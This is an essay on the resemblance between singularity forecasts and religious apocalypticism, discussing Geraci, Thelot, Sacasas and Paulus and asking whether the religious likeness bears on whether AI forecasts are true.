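In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that modern technology and religion had developed together, and that religious belief still ran through the whole technological enterprise. He meant this "literally and historically". L. M. Sacasas quotes him at length in The Convivial Society's *Apocalyptic AI* (2023). Noble's chapter on AI follows researchers who hoped first to copy human thought, then to surpass it, and finally to create immortal minds that would leave the human species behind. The computer designer Danny Hillis, for instance, wanted to build "a machine that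 will be proud of me".

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) lists three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. He finds all three in popular books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) adds that both traditions treat the change as close and inevitable. The table follows Geraci's account, except for the last row, which draws on Collins.

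| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | People learn slowly, forget and die |
| The break | God will soon defeat evil | Machines will soon surpass people |
| The new world | God's kingdom | Cyberspace, then a universe of thinking matter |
| New bodies | Glorified, like those of angels | Minds copied into machines |
| The dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them |
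| Why it must happen | God's plan | Evolution and accelerating technology |
| How people know | A heavenly being tells them | Trends in computing |

Singularity writing resembles ancient apocalypses but also differs from them. Susannah Crockford, in CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021), points out that singularity writers consider the present world ignorant and inadequate, whereas ancient authors considered it morally evil. Singularity writers also assume that minds obey the laws of physics, so engineers could in principle reproduce them. Kurzweil's books are not apocalypses by Collins's definition, because they contain no heavenly messenger or supernatural world. For judging a forecast, the most important difference is the source of the knowledge, because anyone can check a trend in computing against later measurements, unlike a message from an angel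 to a prophet.

The pattern also fits some singularity claims much better than others. Geraci notes that the engineer Kevin Warwick expected people to add computers to their brains, not to abandon their bodies. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require uploaded minds or resurrection, and economic models of runaway growth don't involve eternal life.

Critics often joke that the singularity resembles the Rapture, the belief that God will lift the faithful to heaven just before the final disasters. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls it "the Rapture for nerds", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. In May 2011, on the eve of a date some Christians had set for the Second Coming, First Things' *The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common* listed parallels such as a specific moment and a reliance on faith. The theologian Cole-Turner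 made a longer, academic comparison in *The Singularity and the Rapture*. In an essay on Kurzweil hosted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the novelist Cory Doctorow could not decide whether the singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief.

The joke compares the singularity with the Rapture, a fairly recent doctrine. Denova points out that the Rapture does not appear in the Book of Revelation. A British minister derived it many centuries later from a passage in one of Paul's letters, because he worried that good Christians would suffer along with everyone else.

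### Where the likeness comes from

Geraci believes that singularity writers inherited the pattern from a culture steeped in Jewish and Christian ideas, but the resemblance alone can't establish that. Collins warned that similar texts need not have a common source, and he thought it very unlikely that even the ancient apocalypses all shared one. People who fear death and hope for something better might invent such stories independently.

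Geraci's best evidence for inheritance is a comparison with Japan, which has advanced robotics but a different religious history. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for the first industrial robots in Japanese factories. Geraci finds that Japanese writers on robots are less inclined to describe an escape from the body into a digital paradise. This is what one would expect if religion shaped the Western forecasts. But Japan differs from the United States in many other ways, and Geraci asks for much more data.

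His explanation has also drawn criticism from within his own field. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) reports Syed Mustafa Ali's objection that the explanation leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism. If Ali is right, the forecasts may appeal to people partly because of fears about who will dominate whom, and less because of hopes of heaven.

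If Geraci is entirely right about the inheritance, that would explain why Americans find the story familiar, but it would not show whether machines can improve themselves. The soundness of Good's argument does not depend on which of the two countries it is read in.

### Whether the likeness makes the forecast false

Some critics treat the likeness as a reason to dismiss the forecast. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds six stages in stories about the end of an age: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot matches each stage to current warnings about superintelligence, with the AI researcher as rescuer. Thelot concludes from these similarities that policymakers should give the warnings less weight, and that the warnings are mainly worth studying for the old, buried fears behind them.

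The conclusion doesn't follow. One of Thelot's illustrations is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last moment. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for Earth, their announcement would fit the first four or five stages well, and a government that ignored it for that reason would make a terrible mistake. The stages are also loose enough to fit events that have already happened. The history of smallpox includes frail bodies, warnings, epidemics, a rescue by vaccine and, since 1980, a world without the disease.

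The likeness could still be weak evidence. It should lower confidence in a forecast if false forecasts of upheaval have this shape more often than true ones do. Suppose 80 percent of false forecasts and 40 percent of true ones have it. Learning that a forecast has the shape then halves the odds that it is true, so someone who had given it a 20 percent chance should lower that to about 11 percent, a noticeable change but far from a refutation. The 80 and 40 percent figures are invented, and Thelot gives no count from which to estimate real ones.

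The closest thing to a count of these predictions is a list Thelot cites of more than 200 dates on which someone expected the end. None of the predictions whose dates have passed came true. The list could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. But it could include a correct prediction that Christ would return or a golden age begin, because people would have been there to notice. A better reason for caution is that most of the entries come from religious traditions, and their failures reveal little about forecasts based on measurements.

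Fear of the "Y2K bug" is a closer comparison. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they would have been unable to tell 2000 from 1900, and some people predicted social and economic chaos. Crockford notes that very few problems occurred. The predictions greatly exaggerated the likely damage, but the fault was real, and programmers had spent years repairing it.

The comparison with religion also settles little, because the evidence about AI has changed since 2018 while the singularity's resemblance to a religion has not. In *Dude you broke the future* (2018), the novelist Charles Stross gave up the singularity as a way of explaining events, remarking that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion". He added that he saw little sign of human-like, self-directed AI arriving soon. By late 2026, AI agents could work alone on software tasks that take a person about a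 week. They may be no more like people than an airliner is like a seagull, to use Stross's comparison, but his point about self-direction has become much weaker.

An argument about the technology can at least turn out to be wrong. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet, whose objections Crockford summarises, argued that an intelligence explosion was impossible, partly because each AI system could do only one kind of task, such as playing Go. Today the same model can write software and prove theorems, so that objection has failed. His other objections, including bottlenecks and diminishing returns, are still serious. Geraci also doubts the forecast for a reason unrelated to its religious form. He writes in *Engineering Prophecies* that its supporters have not properly addressed the leap from useful tools to godlike machines.

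People who prefer to extend trends have another reason not to rely on the religious comparison. Sacasas argues that the Enlightenment kept the old religious ideas under new names: providence became progress, heaven became utopia, and grace became technology. If so, faith in steady improvement also has religious origins, and a forecast of continued 2 percent annual growth would be as suspect as a forecast of a singularity. Both forecasts need to be checked against the numbers.

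### Why a sharp break appeals

The comparison with apocalyptic stories is more useful for explaining why people believe in a singularity than for testing whether they are right. AI Impacts found that large, clear jumps were rare in the technological trends it studied. Apocalyptic stories always include a sudden break, usually within the audience's lifetime. Someone who grew up with these stories may find a sudden jump easier to imagine than decades of uneven change, and so think it more likely.

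Some believers also have a personal reason to prefer an early date. Veneer Magazine describes the appeal of Kurzweil's forecast as the prospect that anyone who can stay alive until the singularity may never have to die. A forecaster who hopes to benefit has a motive to predict a date within their own lifetime. The date could still be right, but this motive is a reason to look harder at how the forecaster arrived at it.

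The opposite bias is also possible. Stross described himself as a vehement atheist, and people who dislike religion may dismiss a technical argument because its supporters sound like preachers.

Such forecasts influence what people do, and they can clearly affect funding long before anyone knows whether they are true. In a survey that Geraci promoted through robotics websites, 30 percent of the hobbyists who answered had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic. The sample was self-selected, so the true share may be lower. Kurzweil also spoke to Congress in favour of research on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with leading Congress to double its spending, though this may give Kurzweil too much credit, since lawmakers had ordinary industrial reasons to support the field.

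Believers reject the comparison. Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, calls the singularity the opposite of religion, because it requires confidence in human skill and science instead of faith in supernatural powers. This is a good answer to the charge that believers are waiting for a miracle, but a weaker defence of the forecast, because confidence in human ability doesn't show that people will achieve a particular thing by a particular date. Kurzweil has also made the distinction harder to maintain by calling his work a "spiritual quest" and writing that people need a new religion.

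The belief that a singularity is inevitable is harder to defend as science. A measured trend has a margin of error and can stop. Writers who say that evolution or the laws of physics guarantee a singularity are claiming more certainty than a fitted curve can provide.

### AI as the end of a world already ending

Sacasas accepts the comparison with apocalypse but uses the word in its old sense of revelation. He writes that AI is apocalyptic in only one narrow sense, because it is "not causing, but rather revealing the end of a world". By "world" he means modernity, the social order of the past few centuries. By "AI" he means the industry and the hopes and fears around it, more than any particular program.

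Sacasas argues that modern societies tried to combine respect for the individual person with a drive to overcome human limits through reason, efficiency and control. For a long time the two seemed to support each other, since better machines made people healthier and freer. He thinks they now conflict, and that economic and technical systems increasingly require people to adapt to them. Modern thinkers had long pictured the ideal person as a rational mind in command of the material world, with the body as an inconvenience. Some of those most attached to this ideal now fear that an artificial mind without a body, which Sacasas sees as the same ideal, will overthrow humanity.

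Fear of AI need not reveal anything about modernity. A person may fear a powerful machine that nobody can control simply because it could do harm.

Sacasas is right only if the old order is failing for reasons that existed before AI, and AI makes the failure visible to people who had missed it. If the damage instead appeared first where companies used AI most, and spread as they used more of it, AI would be a cause. Sacasas offers quotations and reflections on these points, which he calls "fragments", but no measurements.

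Crockford cites a 2017 paper by the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who found that deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol had risen among middle-aged white Americans without college degrees, reversing a long improvement in death rates. They found that lack of work was an important factor. The rise came before the current generation of AI chatbots, so it is the kind of evidence Sacasas needs, but it concerns one group in one country. Sacasas grants that modernity has improved people's lives in important ways, and the fall in child mortality during the twentieth century is a very large improvement to weigh against his examples. The evidence supports the claim that modern economies are failing some people badly, but it doesn't show that modernity is expiring.

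Smaller revelations are easier to establish. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci asks what it would mean if a machine could answer a person's emails. The machine might have become as intelligent as the person. Or people might have come to expect so little from email that an imitation is good enough, in which case the machine's success would reveal something about office life.

Biased software can be revealing in the same way. Thelot notes that hiring algorithms exclude some disabled applicants. If a company trained such a system on its own past decisions, the results might expose a prejudice that nobody had admitted. They could also come from a fault in the software or a poor sample of data, and someone would have to examine the company's past decisions to find out.

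Sacasas also quotes a 1972 exchange in which the philosopher Hans Jonas said that modern projects tend to move towards ultimate situations, although nobody knows what is ultimately desirable. Jonas argued that people should therefore at least refrain from bringing such situations about, and Hannah Arendt agreed. People can apply this practical rule without a date for a singularity, but they need some forecast of which projects could lead to an irreversible outcome.

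### Paulus and the two cities of Revelation

Michael Paulus of Seattle Pacific University uses the older meaning more hopefully. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, a lecture he developed into a 2023 book with the same main title, Paulus (2022) argues that the Book of Revelation can help people judge the technology they already have. He calls the robots in Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* apocalyptic in this sense because they showed audiences what mass production was doing to people, even though nobody had built such a robot.

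Paulus reads Revelation mainly as a book about its own time. Its author, John, addressed it to seven churches in cities under Roman rule. The wicked city of Babylon stands for Rome, and John contrasts it with the New Jerusalem, the city of God. Paulus follows scholars who see both cities as already present in every real city, rather than the New Jerusalem arriving only after Babylon falls. He does so because John announces Babylon's fall before he describes it, and mentions the New Jerusalem's descent long before the final vision. John wanted his readers to recognise which parts of their lives belonged to which city, and to act accordingly.

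This reading leads to a dispute about whether the new world will continue the old one. The French thinker Jacques Ellul believed that technological society had become an independent force that people could no longer direct, and that only God could replace it. "There is no continuity", he wrote of the passage from the old world to the new. Paulus answers that in the last chapters of Revelation the nations bring their glory into the New Jerusalem, so God transforms and keeps much of what people have made. Readers who share a sacred text can still disagree about whether the future will break with the past, and the text can't settle that question for AI.

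Paulus also places AI in a long history of changes in how people handle information. Early humans learned to reflect on it, cities created institutions to organise it, writing preserved it, and computers now process it automatically. These stages resemble Hanson's sequence of growth modes, but Paulus attaches no growth rates to them, and they provide no basis for estimating when another will begin.

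From all this he draws what he calls an apocalyptic scorecard, a set of questions to ask about any AI system:

- Does it leave people able to reflect on their goals and revise them?
- Does it strengthen their ability to act, or weaken it?
- Does it help them gain knowledge and wisdom?
- Does it advance justice and peace?
- When it fails, how can people resist, reform or reject it?

A school or a hospital could ask these questions today, whether superintelligence is a year or a century away. An atheist could ask them too, which makes them more suitable for public use but suggests that they depend less on Revelation than Paulus thinks. They also have no scale or threshold, so two careful people could reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

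### Revelation, jumps and trends

None of these writers compares revelation with trend forecasting, so the comparison is an inference from what they say about each.

| | Trend | Sudden jump | Revelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Past measurements | A reason why old patterns should fail | Something overlooked in the present |
| View of the future | A range, if the trend lasts | A break with the past | Often a final outcome, seldom a rate |
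| Evidence against it | Later figures outside the range | The old trend continues past the date | The hidden thing is absent, or was never hidden |

Revelation in the old sense is closer to the trend frame in that both direct attention to what already exists. Someone waiting for a singularity in 2045 may overlook changes that have been accumulating for years, whereas Sacasas and Paulus ask what those changes have already produced. People can also read the 1960 population equation as a warning about its own time.

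An apocalypse in this sense makes something hidden visible, which is also the reverse of Vinge's claim. He expected the course of events, which people can now see, to become hidden. Both ideas could be true of AI if it exposed weaknesses in present institutions while making their future harder to predict.

But the ancient writers did more than follow trends. They also promised a final salvation, and in Denova's account the Essenes, a Jewish group that settled near the Dead Sea in the second century BCE, believed that God had fixed the whole of history and that human effort could not change it. This belief fits neither frame, because people who extend trends expect the future to depend on whether present causes continue, and Vinge thought people could still influence how a singularity began. Kurzweil comes closest to the Essenes when he treats the outcome as inevitable.

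Apocalypses also rarely made predictions that could be measured. Daniel, for example, predicts persecution for "a time, times and half a time". Apocalypses used coded language partly because open criticism of a ruler was dangerous, and Denova notes that this made them extremely easy to reinterpret. Later readers could identify the same beast or deceiver as Attila, Napoleon or Hitler. A prophecy that fits every century can't be proven wrong, so its survival isn't evidence that it was right. The claim that AI reveals the end of modernity has the same weakness unless someone states what would count as modernity continuing.

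A revelation can still lead to a useful forecast by showing people that they have been measuring the wrong thing. If a machine's success at email suggests that few people read their messages closely, a researcher can measure how many do each year and see whether the number is rising or falling.
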